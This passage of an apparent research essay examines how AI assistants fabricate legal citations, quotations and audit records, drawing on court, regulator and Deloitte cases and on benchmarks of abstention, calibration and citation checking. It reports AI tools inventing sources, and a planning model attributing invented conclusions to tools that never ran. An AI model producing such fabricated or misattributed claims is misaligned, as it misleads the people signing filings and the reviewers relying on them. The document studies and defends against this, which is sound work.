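The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 of the AI-looking cases reached a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but AI may not have caused it. People whose weak claims lawyers had turned down may be more likely to use a chatbot. The score also misclassifies some complaints, and many recent cases haven't finished.

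Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy, and finds evidence only of access to drafting. He thinks drafting still has value, because a person whose claim is dismissed has at least been heard. However, the people using AI to draft complaints may not be the poorest litigants. Plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written did not have their court fees waived more often than other plaintiffs by a statistically significant margin.

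Neither study can show whether an assistant should refuse to draft a filing. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people a draft, a referral or a refusal, and follow their cases. Both studies also concern federal court, and Cohen-Sasson looks only at plaintiffs, who choose to sue, unlike a tenant facing eviction.

### An eviction answer due tomorrow

Suppose Mr Haddad opens an AI assistant at nine in the evening. His landlord has sued to evict him for not paying rent in May and June, and his answer to the lawsuit is due the next day. If he files nothing, the court can rule for the landlord without hearing his side. He has the court papers, his lease, a notice from the landlord and his bank records. He asks the assistant to draft an answer "with strong cases".

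| What the assistant offers | What he could file tomorrow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a one-page briefing | Nothing, unless he finds a lawyer in time | He loses by default |
| A full brief with marked citations | A long document he has no time to check | He files invented cases |
| An answer based on his facts and papers | A short answer | He omits a defence or admits too much |
| A guide to checking cases | Nothing by itself | The night runs out |
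| A referral to legal aid | Whatever a lawyer can do in the morning | The office is closed or full |

The short answer is the best place to start. An answer mainly admits or denies what the landlord has alleged and states any defences, so it rarely needs a case. The assistant can work from his papers:

> Paragraph 4 (unpaid rent for May and June): Denied. I paid $1,150 on May 2 and $1,150 on June 3. My bank records are attached.
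>
> Paragraph 6 (proper notice): Denied. The notice is dated June 24, and the landlord filed this case on June 30. Clause 14 of the lease gives me ten days to pay after a written notice.

Mr Haddad can check every sentence against the papers on his table. The ten-day rule comes from his own lease, so the assistant doesn't need to recall any law. Leaving out cases probably does him little harm at this stage, since complaints with more citations did no better in Cohen-Sasson's data.

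The draft could still harm Mr Haddad. The landlord may have taped the notice to the door when local law requires someone to hand it over. A housing lawyer would ask about delivery at once, but Mr Haddad doesn't know it matters, and a citation rule would not catch the problem. Some courts refuse to hear a defence that is missing from the answer. The assistant should therefore ask how he received the notice, put his reply in the answer as a plain fact, and tell him that delivery may matter.

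He needs a referral as well as the draft. The assistant can point him to the local legal aid office and the court's self-help centre, if there is one, and suggest that he ask the clerk whether the court has its own answer form. It should also ask him to confirm the deadline and filing method on the summons. He can give a legal aid lawyer the one-page briefing from the review gate along with the draft. If the lawyer sees him only after he has filed, she can ask the court to let him amend the answer.

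Software can make the handover easier. One plugin in Anthropic's directory passes a user's whole conversation to a LegalZoom attorney and shows which attorneys are available and when. It requires a paid business plan, so it won't help Mr Haddad, but a legal aid office could use the same design.

The checking guide becomes useful if the landlord later files a motion that depends on a point of law, because Mr Haddad will then need authority and may have two or three weeks to reply. A clinic tool listed in the modified copy of Anthropic's repository gives law students statutes to check, areas of case law and search terms, described as "leads, not cites". He could use the same kind of list to search CourtListener, if the assistant also explained how to tell a court's ruling from its summary of one side's argument. An assistant that follows the source-first rule could open the opinions with him.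 He should still ask a lawyer to read the result, and he will have a better chance of finding one by then.

The harm from waiting for a reviewer depends on what happens in the meantime. Someone who wants to start a lawsuit can often spend a week looking for a lawyer, unless a time limit is about to expire. An assistant could have told Dela Torre to get a second lawyer's opinion before it drafted her motion, and she would probably have lost little by the delay, but Mr Haddad could lose his home if he waits.

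## Whether the same rule fits regulatory submissions and audit reports

Mr Haddad can check his eviction answer himself, and his landlord's lawyer can look up any case he cites later. But in a drug application or an audit, many of the sources belong to one company, and readers of the finished document may never see them.

Even a brief relies partly on sources that aren't in any case database. ChatGPT invented police testimony in a brief appealing a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A citation lookup can't catch that, because the only way to check what a witness said is to read the trial record. Regulatory submissions and audit reports also make many claims about what a particular record says.

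### Submissions to regulators

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its study reports and data, and cites published research and the agency's own guidance. The FDA's reviewers can compare a claim with the data, but a competitor or a patient group often can't, because the agency keeps trade secrets and confidential commercial information private. Public comments on a proposed rule are more like court filings, since opponents can read them and look up their sources.

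A false statement to a regulator can be penalized more heavily than a lawyer's false citation, which typically brings a fine. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Carelessly citing a study that doesn't exist would rarely meet that test, but it could still delay a review and make the agency doubt the rest of the application.

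Regulators have said less about AI drafting than courts have. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only helps write the submission. The European Medicines Agency addressed drafting more directly in a 2024 paper on AI and medicines. When companies use AI to write product information, the agency expects them to keep it under close human supervision and to check that the text is factually correct before they submit it.

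False claims have already reached public bodies. In 2023 a group of accounting academics told an Australian Senate inquiry that KPMG had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a scandal over financial advice. KPMG had never audited the bank. One of the academics, who had used Google's Bard chatbot, apologised. In May 2025 a US government commission on children's health published a report citing several studies that don't exist. The news site NOTUS discovered the errors, and the White House blamed formatting. Outsiders could spot the errors in both cases because the documents were public.

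To check a confidential source, the assistant has to search the company's own documents. Suppose a company asks for a sentence on how well its drug prevents relapses (the details are invented). The evidence is in Study 014, which the company has never published. An assistant that assumes a study is fabricated because it isn't in the medical literature would wrongly flag this one. In the company's document system, the assistant finds that relapses fell by 18% among all patients and by 30% among those under 65. An honest sentence gives the 18%, or makes clear that the 30% applies only to patients under 65.

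The citation should give the report's number, version and page. The version matters because an interim report may contain different figures, much as a later decision can change the law. If the company also publishes a redacted copy of the submission, outside readers won't be able to open a link to the report, so the assistant should say who holds it. Citing a published paper that anyone can open instead would be worse if the paper supports a weaker claim.

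### What counts as evidence in an audit

An auditor's report on a company's accounts is short and cites few sources, mainly accounting and auditing standards. An assistant can check these like any other citation, including whether the edition was in force for the year under audit. The report's most important claim is that the auditor did enough work to justify the opinion. The evidence for this is in the working papers, a file of tests, documents and conclusions that shareholders don't see.

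The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain sufficient evidence that is relevant and reliable. More of the same weak evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than the company's own records, and asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about its internal controls. The international standard, ISA 500, also requires sufficient and appropriate evidence.

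These requirements go beyond checking that a source exists and supports the claim. A court opinion is itself authority for what the court held, but a genuine invoice may record a sale that never happened, so the auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or test the company's controls over it. If the company passes on an electronic file from an outsider, such as a PDF bank statement, the auditor should find out how the company received it, and test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. An assistant that opens the PDF and quotes the balance correctly hasn't shown that the balance is right.

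### Claims that somebody did the work

The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, covers the work itself. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires a file to show that "the work was in fact performed", who did it, who reviewed it and when they reviewed it. The file should identify any documents the auditors inspected. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to follow what happened. When the PCAOB adopted the standard, it explained that initials on a checklist are not enough without proper documentation of the completed steps.

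An assistant can easily get this wrong, because descriptions of audit tests follow a pattern just as legal citations do. Suppose an auditor asks it to write up a test of sales (the example is invented). It might produce:

> We selected 25 sales invoices, compared each one with a signed delivery note, and found no exceptions.

The file contains a list of 25 invoice numbers, 22 signed delivery notes and a checklist with the initials "RM" beside the test. Every item is real, but the sentence is still false, or at least unsupported. An assistant that reports only what the file shows would write:

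> The file lists 25 sales invoices and holds signed delivery notes for 22. There are no delivery notes for invoices 137, 407 and 647. RM initialled the checklist, but the file does not show who compared the documents, when, or with what result. [OPEN: RM to complete the test or add the record of it]

The three missing notes may reflect a filing mistake or sales that the company never delivered. The smooth version would have hidden both possibilities. It would also have left out information the auditor may have to keep, because AS 1215 requires the file to include significant findings that contradict the final conclusions.

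The same rule should apply when the assistant does the comparison itself. It should write that software compared the invoices with the delivery notes, list the files it opened, and leave a space for the reviewer's name. "We inspected" would credit people with work they didn't do. A log can prove that the software opened 22 delivery notes, but somebody still has to check that it read the quantities correctly.

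The deadline for completing an audit file makes invented records more dangerous. Auditors must finish assembling the file within 14 days of releasing their report. After that they can't delete anything, and any addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If they later discover that someone may have skipped a test, the PCAOB requires persuasive evidence that the test took place, and a spoken explanation alone isn't enough. An assistant could write a convincing record of the test in seconds. It should refuse, and offer to list what is missing or draft a dated note explaining the gap.

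Bad documentation can lead to penalties even if nobody shows that the accounts were wrong. In 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a firm and one of its partners for several violations, including failing to document five audits properly, according to the PCAOB's *All Preparer Updates*.

### What audit regulators have said about AI

In March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative AI, the first from any audit regulator according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The guidance covers systems in which one model plans a job and hands parts of it to other models or programs. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists among the risks that the coordinating model invents conclusions and attributes them to the other models or programs. An auditor could then read that a check found no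 problems when no part of the system ran it.

In one of the FRC's two hypothetical examples, a model summarises a client's board minutes to help the auditor look for risks. Software first divides the minutes into sections with fixed identifiers, and the model has to cite a section for everything it includes. The auditor still reads the minutes. The FRC expects the citations to discourage invention and make review easier. Easier review is the more likely benefit, because the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested sometimes cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support.

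The FRC allows much lighter checking in its other example. A tool scores a client's sales contracts for signs of risk and picks the ones the auditor will test. Nobody reviews each contract's score. The firm relies on its earlier tests of the tool, on the auditor's general knowledge of the client, and on the tool flagging uncertain cases for human help. The auditor records on the file that an AI tool chose the sample, which contracts it chose and why, and what testing followed.

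This is reasonable for choosing which contracts to examine, since people then review the selected ones themselves. The main danger is that the tool never selects a risky contract, so the audit could miss the problem even if every statement in the file is true. An assistant describing this test should therefore say that the tool selected contracts scoring above a threshold, not that the auditors reviewed all the contracts.

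The PCAOB has relied more on its general standards. Its staff consulted large audit firms in 2024 and found that they used generative AI mainly for administration and research. The firms didn't see existing standards as an obstacle, according to WICPA's *PCAOB releases report on auditors and generative AI* (2024). The board amended its rules on computer-assisted analysis that year, but CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* notes that the amendments don't specifically cover AI. An auditor who uses an assistant must therefore meet the ordinary requirements for evidence and documentation.

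Pressure for something more specific has grown. In letters to the PCAOB, auditors, investors and lawmakers put AI near the top of the threats they wanted it to address (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job. In October the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, issued a practice aid warning auditors that AI can distort evidence and judgment unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

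### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented failure by an accounting firm comes from its consultancy work. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their welfare payments. Deloitte called its work an independent assurance review. The review assessed the system against law and policy and was not an audit of financial statements.

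Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed false references to his colleagues' work, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story in August, according to Accounting Times. Letters and emails that DEWR later released include the journalist's questions about four sources:

| Source named in the report | What was wrong |
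|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on administrative justice in the welfare state, cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that it doesn't exist |
| Another 2021 book by Crawford, on administrative discretion | Crawford confirmed that it doesn't exist |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams in a law journal | The journalist found no sign that it exists |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney on automating compliance | Carney wrote an article in that issue, but under a different title |

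Carney's article was also a poor fit for the point Deloitte cited it for. According to the journalist, Deloitte used it to back a recommendation about designing software in separate modules, but Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would not have fixed this mismatch. The report contained more than a dozen fake references in all, and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling, according to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*.

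Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, its team gave AI tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff trained in responsible AI use reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

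This account doesn't fully explain the two nonexistent books. Either the AI changed or added to an accurate source list while formatting it, or the books were already on the list. Deloitte's letter doesn't establish which happened. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, so a tool may have turned real posts into imaginary books. Using software to compare the footnotes with the list would have exposed a change made during formatting, but not a mistake already in the list.

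The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. By then, Deloitte had acknowledged that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

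Deloitte repaid that instalment, about 22% of a A$440,000 contract. The Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* attributes the figures to finance officials' evidence to a Senate hearing.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the firm sent DEWR a new version on 26 September 2025. In it, the firm corrected the references and the summary of the court case, edited the text for clarity, and disclosed the agreed use of AI on computer code. Deloitte's letter describing the changes doesn't list any disclosure about the AI tools that had handled the citations. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

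Deloitte maintained that none of the September changes affected its findings or recommendations. That may be true of the findings about computer code, which didn't depend on academic articles. The claim is less reassuring for the legal and policy arguments. If a recommendation is just as sound without its source, the source added no support, and citing it gave readers a false impression of how well supported the recommendation was.

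### Cases from 2026 that come closer to audit

In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations denied its claims about their use of the technology (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). This is closer to an audit error than citing a fake book is, because the false statements were about what real organisations had done. Checking that UBS exists would not have shown a reader whether the claim about it was true.

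In July, fake footnotes were also found in reports from PwC's Middle East business. Constantin (2026) reports in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* that one web address in the notes ended in "chatgpt.com". Gaetano (2026) judged in *False info, real problems* that even the largest accounting firms had not brought hallucinations under control by September.

None of these documents was a financial-statement audit, so they don't show that AI has put invented tests into audit files, but they also give little reason to think it hasn't. Rudge could read Deloitte's report and UBS could read KPMG's, but an audit client normally can't see the working papers and may be glad of a clean opinion. The people most likely to notice an invented test are the firm's own reviewers and the regulator's inspectors, who examine only some audits. An audit file has fewer hostile readers than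 a brief, so an assistant needs to be more careful with it.

### Applying the four views

The source-first rule needs the most adjustment. In a regulatory submission, "opened" has to include confidential documents that the assistant reads in the company's system. In an audit, the assistant also needs evidence of who did the work and what they found before it says anyone tested a record.

| View | Court brief | Regulatory submission | Audit report |
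|---|---|---|---|
| The signer checks | Matches the legal duty. Fits badly when the signer has no lawyer or database | The company can check its own studies. Fits badly when one person signs for the work of many specialist teams | The lead auditor can check the file. Fits badly when the assistant wrote the file and made up the tests |
| The assistant marks unchecked claims | Helps the signer find recalled cases. Fits badly when edits remove the marks | Useful while results are provisional. Fits badly if the mark doesn't say which version of a study needs checking | Useful for showing missing work. Fits badly if someone treats the mark as a substitute for doing the test |
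| The assistant cites only what it has opened | Prevents most invented cases. Fits badly when the case is behind a paywall | Works inside the company's document system. Fits badly when outside readers can't follow a link to a confidential study | Prevents invented records. Fits badly as a complete rule, because a genuine record can be false or untested |
| A professional reviews it first | Can catch missed defences. Fits badly when a deadline is hours away | Drug companies already employ specialists. Fits badly for a member of the public commenting on a proposed rule | Auditing standards already require review. Fits badly when the reviewer sees a tidy summary and not the evidence |

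## Whether models know when they have no authority, and how to test it

An assistant that marks only its doubtful citations has to tell them from the sound ones, and one that abstains has to recognise when it has nothing suitable to cite. If a model is as confident in *Orlin v. Pace*, the invented case in the tenant's brief, as in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it will mark both or neither, and the lawyer won't learn which to check first.

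An assistant can avoid part of this problem by marking every citation it recalled from memory, as Anthropic's plugins do, but it still can't rank the recalled cases by risk. The source-first rule depends less on the model's judgment of itself, because a search for *Orlin* finds nothing however sure the model was. The rule still depends on that judgment once the model has opened a real opinion, because a model that can't recognise that the opinion doesn't address a point may cite it for that point anyway.

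Researchers can test whether a model knows when it has no authority for a claim by removing the right answer and seeing whether the model abstains. They can also ask for its confidence and see whether it is lower when the model is wrong. Neither test requires deciding what a model "knows" in any deeper sense.

### Choosing a holding when none is right

Demir came closest to testing the problem a lawyer faces. He used CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case and originally stated its holding in brackets after the citation. The dataset's makers blanked out the holding and offered five candidates, the real one and four similarly worded holdings from other cases. Demir took 5,314 of these items and added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of them, chosen at random, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another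 case, which made "none" the right answer.

In one passage, a court declines to introduce a new remedy for the losing party and cites *In re Bernal*. With the real holding removed from the candidates, all six general language models chose a holding from a different case. That holding had the right vocabulary but was about whether a party had sought a remedy in time.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first of them, Jev, came out in September 2026.

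| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | General | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | General | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | General | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
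| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Jev chose a wrong holding least often, but it also answered "none" on about a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Much of its advantage comes from answering "none" more readily. A user can make a decision model more or less cautious by changing the probability threshold at which it abstains. When Demir compared the models at the same rate of needless abstention, Gemini recognised more of the unanswerable items than any decision model.

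Using two models together worked better than using either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider had picked the same option, and sent everything else to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while correct answers fell only slightly, from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, needless reviews, where the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% of items to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

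None of the ten is among the strongest models of late 2026. Demir chose mostly cheap, fast ones and ran the general models at low reasoning settings, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. More reasoning might help, but he cites AbstentionBench, a comparison across 20 datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them abstain less. The multiple-choice format also makes abstaining easier than it is in practice, because it lists "none" as an option and a request for a brief does not.

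### Recalling authorities from memory

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for authorities without giving them a database. The 23,646 test items came from 1,000 real US opinions. In one task, a lawyer in New Jersey describes a client who was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant, and asks which cases to cite. The reference answer is the list of cases the court cited in its opinion. In the other tasks, the model had to complete a partial list, find an error in a citation, name the case behind an anonymised story, or decide whether a named case was the right one.

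The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100 on recalling the list and 6.35 on completing it. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the answers that scored 40 or less on the case-recall tasks named a specific authority instead of abstaining. The exception was GPT-5-mini, at 89%.

These results show that the models seldom abstain when asked for a list of cases, but not that 94% of the failures were inventions. Chen and colleagues counted a real and relevant case as a miss if the court had not cited it. They also told the models to list cases directly and cut answers off at 400 tokens, although some of the reference lists ran to more than a dozen citations.

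Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking a citation than at recalling one, but their marking scheme weakens that conclusion. On the error-finding task, a model earned two points out of five for wrongly reporting an error in a sound citation, and two for spotting a real error without correcting it. A model that called every citation wrong and never supplied a correction would therefore score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

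They also tried telling three small models not to guess when uncertain of the exact citation. The share of failures in which the model gave a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3 14B, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. None of the three got noticeably more citations right. Most of the 21 models in the main test were also small and openly available, and the commercial ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are at least a generation old.

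How well a model abstains also depends on which law the user asks about. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) compared models' answers about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, with their answers about Saudi Arabia's. She wrote 60 questions on each law, in both Arabic and English, and put them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which she chose because they were free to use. The instructions expressly allowed the models to answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

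When Alrajeh asked the models which article governed a subject, they were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR. On the Saudi law, they named a wrong article 60% to 77% of the time, whether she asked in Arabic or English. She calls these answers fabrications, but they generally cited a real article about something else, so they are unsupported citations. Two in five of the wrong answers to answerable Saudi questions cited an article within three of the right one, so a reader who doesn't know the law would have trouble noticing the error.

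Some of Alrajeh's questions had no right answer. One asked which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in separate regulations. The models correctly abstained on 89% of such questions about the GDPR but only half of those about the Saudi law. Because of limits on free use, she collected only 372 of 720 planned responses, including just 55 from Gemini, so the percentages are rough. The difference between the two laws is still far too large for the missing responses to explain. A firm that tests an assistant on well-known law will therefore learn little about how it behaves on a statute that few people have written about.

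### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, covers more recent systems with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from many fields. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives this rate as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

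Strong models therefore differ in how often they guess. But the guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. One answers 80 correctly and guesses on 60% of the other 20, so it gives 12 wrong answers. The other answers 30 correctly and guesses on 20% of the other 70, so it gives 14. The second model's guessing rate is a third of the first's, yet it makes more errors and is much less useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model poorly suited to legal research, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis.

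Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that penalises wrong answers. In the same earlier ranking, GPT-6 Astra came first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, although Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, at 67%.

These are short factual questions, and a model that declines to name the year of an obscure treaty may still invent a citation when it is writing a brief and the paragraph seems to call for one. The results are a reason to expect the best current models to do better than those in the legal tests, but no published legal test yet shows by how much.

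### How sure is sure enough

No model will be certain about every citation, so an assistant needs a rule for when to present one without marking it as uncertain. The rule depends on how much harm is done by leaving a wrong citation unmarked, compared with marking a correct one.

Let p be the probability that a citation is right. Suppose an unnecessary review is a loss of 1 unit, and a wrong citation that goes into the draft unmarked is a loss of k units. Leaving the citation unmarked has an expected loss of k(1 − p), because the loss occurs only if the citation is wrong. Marking it for review has an expected loss of p, because the review is unnecessary only if the citation is right. Leaving it unmarked therefore has the lower expected loss when k(1 − p) is less than p, or equivalently when p is greater than k/(k + 1).

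| Cost of a wrong citation, in unnecessary reviews (k) | Leave unmarked only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

One could object that a lookup takes the same time whether or not it finds an error. If every review counts as 1 unit, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/k, which is 80% for k = 5 and 90% for k = 10. The two versions of the threshold differ a lot when errors do little harm and hardly at all when they do serious harm.

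For every 100 items, Gemini alone has a loss of 18.4k + 3.0 units, while Demir's pairing of Gemini with pplx-decider has a loss of 9.4k + 12.7. The pair has the lower loss when k is above about 1.1, so almost any lawyer should prefer it. At k = 10, Demir found that the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of all items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

He used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations because nobody has measured k for legal research. It could be much higher. If looking up a case costs $50 of a lawyer's time and a false citation costs $5,000 in penalties and wasted work, k is 100. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should choose the threshold, not the vendor, which seems right because the consequences differ so much between users. For a tenant with no access to a case database, a needless mark may mean dropping a good argument, a far greater loss than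 ten minutes.

The threshold decides only what the assistant marks. The signer still has to read the cases, marked or not.

### Calibration

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the citations to which it gives 80% confidence should be right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with more weight given to bands with more answers.

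Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 100 citations, but only 60 are right. At k = 10, the rule leaves all of them unmarked, and the 40 wrong ones bring a penalty of 400 units. Marking all 100 would have brought a penalty of 60. If a model is overconfident, a sensible rule can do much worse than marking every citation.

In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence along with its answer. When no holding was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time. Its stated confidence in those choices averaged 91%, well above the threshold for k = 5 and about equal to the threshold for k = 10. The model's calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. Alrajeh found a similar pattern in her test, where 91% of the wrong citations had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

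Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A developer can then use examples with known answers to choose a confidence level below which the model should abstain. Demir tried this with GPT-6 Luna. Abstaining below 90% stated confidence reduced its wrong choices to about the level he got by letting a decision model veto them. But a cut-off works only for questions like the ones used to set it. One chosen on GDPR questions would have let through most of the wrong citations to the Saudi law.

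Good calibration also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to match Jev's probabilities, which cut its calibration error from 0.50 to 0.025. It still chose a wrong holding in 31% of the unanswerable items and abstained on 25% of the answerable ones. Calibration does give the lawyer a probability she can use to decide what to check.

A model's internal calculations may be a better guide to whether a citation is real than the confidence it states. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this on Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, by recording the numbers it computed internally as it processed 4,587 of its own citations. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on about half of the citations to separate real from fabricated, then tested it on the rest, which came from different questions. Given one real and one fabricated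 citation, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A measure of question difficulty did little better than chance.

Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows its citation is fake. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements was useless on citations, so this is not a general lie detector. The study also tested only one small model in compressed form, and users of commercial assistants can't see the internal numbers. Still, the result suggests that developers could build better warnings than they get by asking a model how sure it is.

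### Noticing that an opened source is silent

Opening a cited source confirms that it exists, but the model must still check whether it supports the claim. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to say whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

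The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though the researchers had also used it in building the test. Overall, the seven models judged 4.3% of the contradicted claims to be supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 49% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Models did worst on claims that referred to a plausible precedent the decision never mentioned, getting 72% right on average.

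Some of the errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal about leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone. Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as not addressed because the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. That section covers the offence, and a lawyer would probably accept the description. Models got this item wrong by relying on what they had learned about the law. That knowledge was correct here, but the same habit is dangerous when the user wants to know what a particular opinion contains.

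Checking a pincite is harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a paragraph of legal writing and the text of the page it cited. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic. A few of the pages labeled wrong may have supported the point, since legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

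A checker can catch more errors by raising more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and flagged 35% of the correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. In a brief with 100 citations, five of them to a wrong page, GPT-4o would miss about two errors and raise 33 needless flags, while Opus would miss about three and raise four. GPT-4o is the better choice only if missing one error is worse than making about 24 needless checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many wrong pages as GPT-4o but flagged only 12% of the correct citations, so catching more errors doesn't always bring that many false alarms.

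Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among checkers that can search for sources. They planted errors in half of their excerpts from real briefs. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right 76% of the time when it flagged a passage, compared with 41% for GPT-5. But it found 63% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 found 84%. Most careful briefs contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in practice.

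### Why a failed lookup does not prove invention

It is easy to check that a well-known case exists, but harder to know what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Suppose a set of 1,000 citations includes 20 invented ones, and the database lacks 5% of the 980 real ones. The search will fail on all 20 invented citations and on 49 real ones, so only 29% of the 69 citations it can't find are invented.

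Naboulsi measured how often automated citation checks fail. Software compared citations from models' answers on law, science and medicine with five databases, including CourtListener, and labelled each one real, fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi then labelled a sample of 50 by hand without seeing the software's labels. The two sets of labels matched for 23 of the 50 citations (46%). Naboulsi found 44 of the 50 to be real and sound, so at least 21 of the software's 27 errors were failures to confirm real works.

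In a second stage, a language model with web search re-examined everything the software hadn't confirmed, and agreement rose to 96%, though calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations, with many more fabrications, the two stages together were right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Of 60 citations that the model called fabricated, 12 were not.

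Matching a citation to a real work didn't prove the citation was sound either. Of 20 citations that the software had matched, Naboulsi judged only 12 to be sound. A search can match a real title even when the citation lists the wrong authors.

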